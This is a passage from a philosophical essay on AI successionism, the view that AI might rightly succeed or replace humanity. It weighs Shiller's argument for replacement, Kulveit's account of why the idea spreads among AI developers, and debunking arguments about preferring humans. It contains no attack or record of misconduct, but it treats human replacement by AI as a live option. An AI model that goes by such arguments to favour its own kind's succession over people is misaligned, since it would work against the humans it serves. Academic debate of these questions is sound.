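Calling an attachment a bias also assumes that it should not influence the judgement in question. A judge who favours her nephew in court is biased, but nobody calls her biased for paying his school fees instead of a stranger's. Williams would say that preferring humans is more like paying the fees, while Singer would say it is more like favouring him in court. Shiller needs an argument against Williams before he can treat the preference as a bias.

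Opponents of replacement explain successionism in a similar way. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the idea spreads because it relieves a painful conflict. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they work to speed it up, and almost everyone wants to think of themselves as a hero. People also find it sad to think of becoming obsolete and frightening to think of catastrophe. Someone who sees AI as humanity's rightful heir can believe that her work is heroic, that history is on her side and that the future will be good.

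Kulveit thinks that people can assemble this belief from existing ideas, such as contempt for human cruelty, the widening of moral concern to new groups, or the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children". He expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to advanced AI development. His account is plausible, but he supports it with quotations instead of measurements. One could test it by comparing AI developers with people who know the same arguments but have no part in building AI. The account also fits some successionists better than others, since a person who has always trusted technological progress may never have felt the conflict.

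Kulveit doesn't claim that this explanation refutes successionism. He believes successionism is false and dangerous for other reasons, for example that most humans want their children to inherit the future. He is right to separate the explanation from his objections, because a belief can be true even if people have a motive to hold it. Someone who has just bought a house by a river has a strong motive to believe that it won't flood, so we should check the flood maps rather than rely on his assurances, but the maps may show that he is right.

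Kulveit's account is a reason not to treat an AI researcher's confidence in successionism as evidence that it is true. It doesn't affect Shiller's argument for replacement, which people who have never worked in AI can check.

Some critics believe that EMPTY is worse than CONTINUE only because it seems obvious to them. Explaining where a belief came from weakens the case for it more when it has no other support. If natural selection would have given these critics their belief whether or not it was true, the strength of their conviction is poor evidence for it. But natural selection presumably also made us enjoy happiness and hate pain, and few people conclude from this that pain isn't bad.
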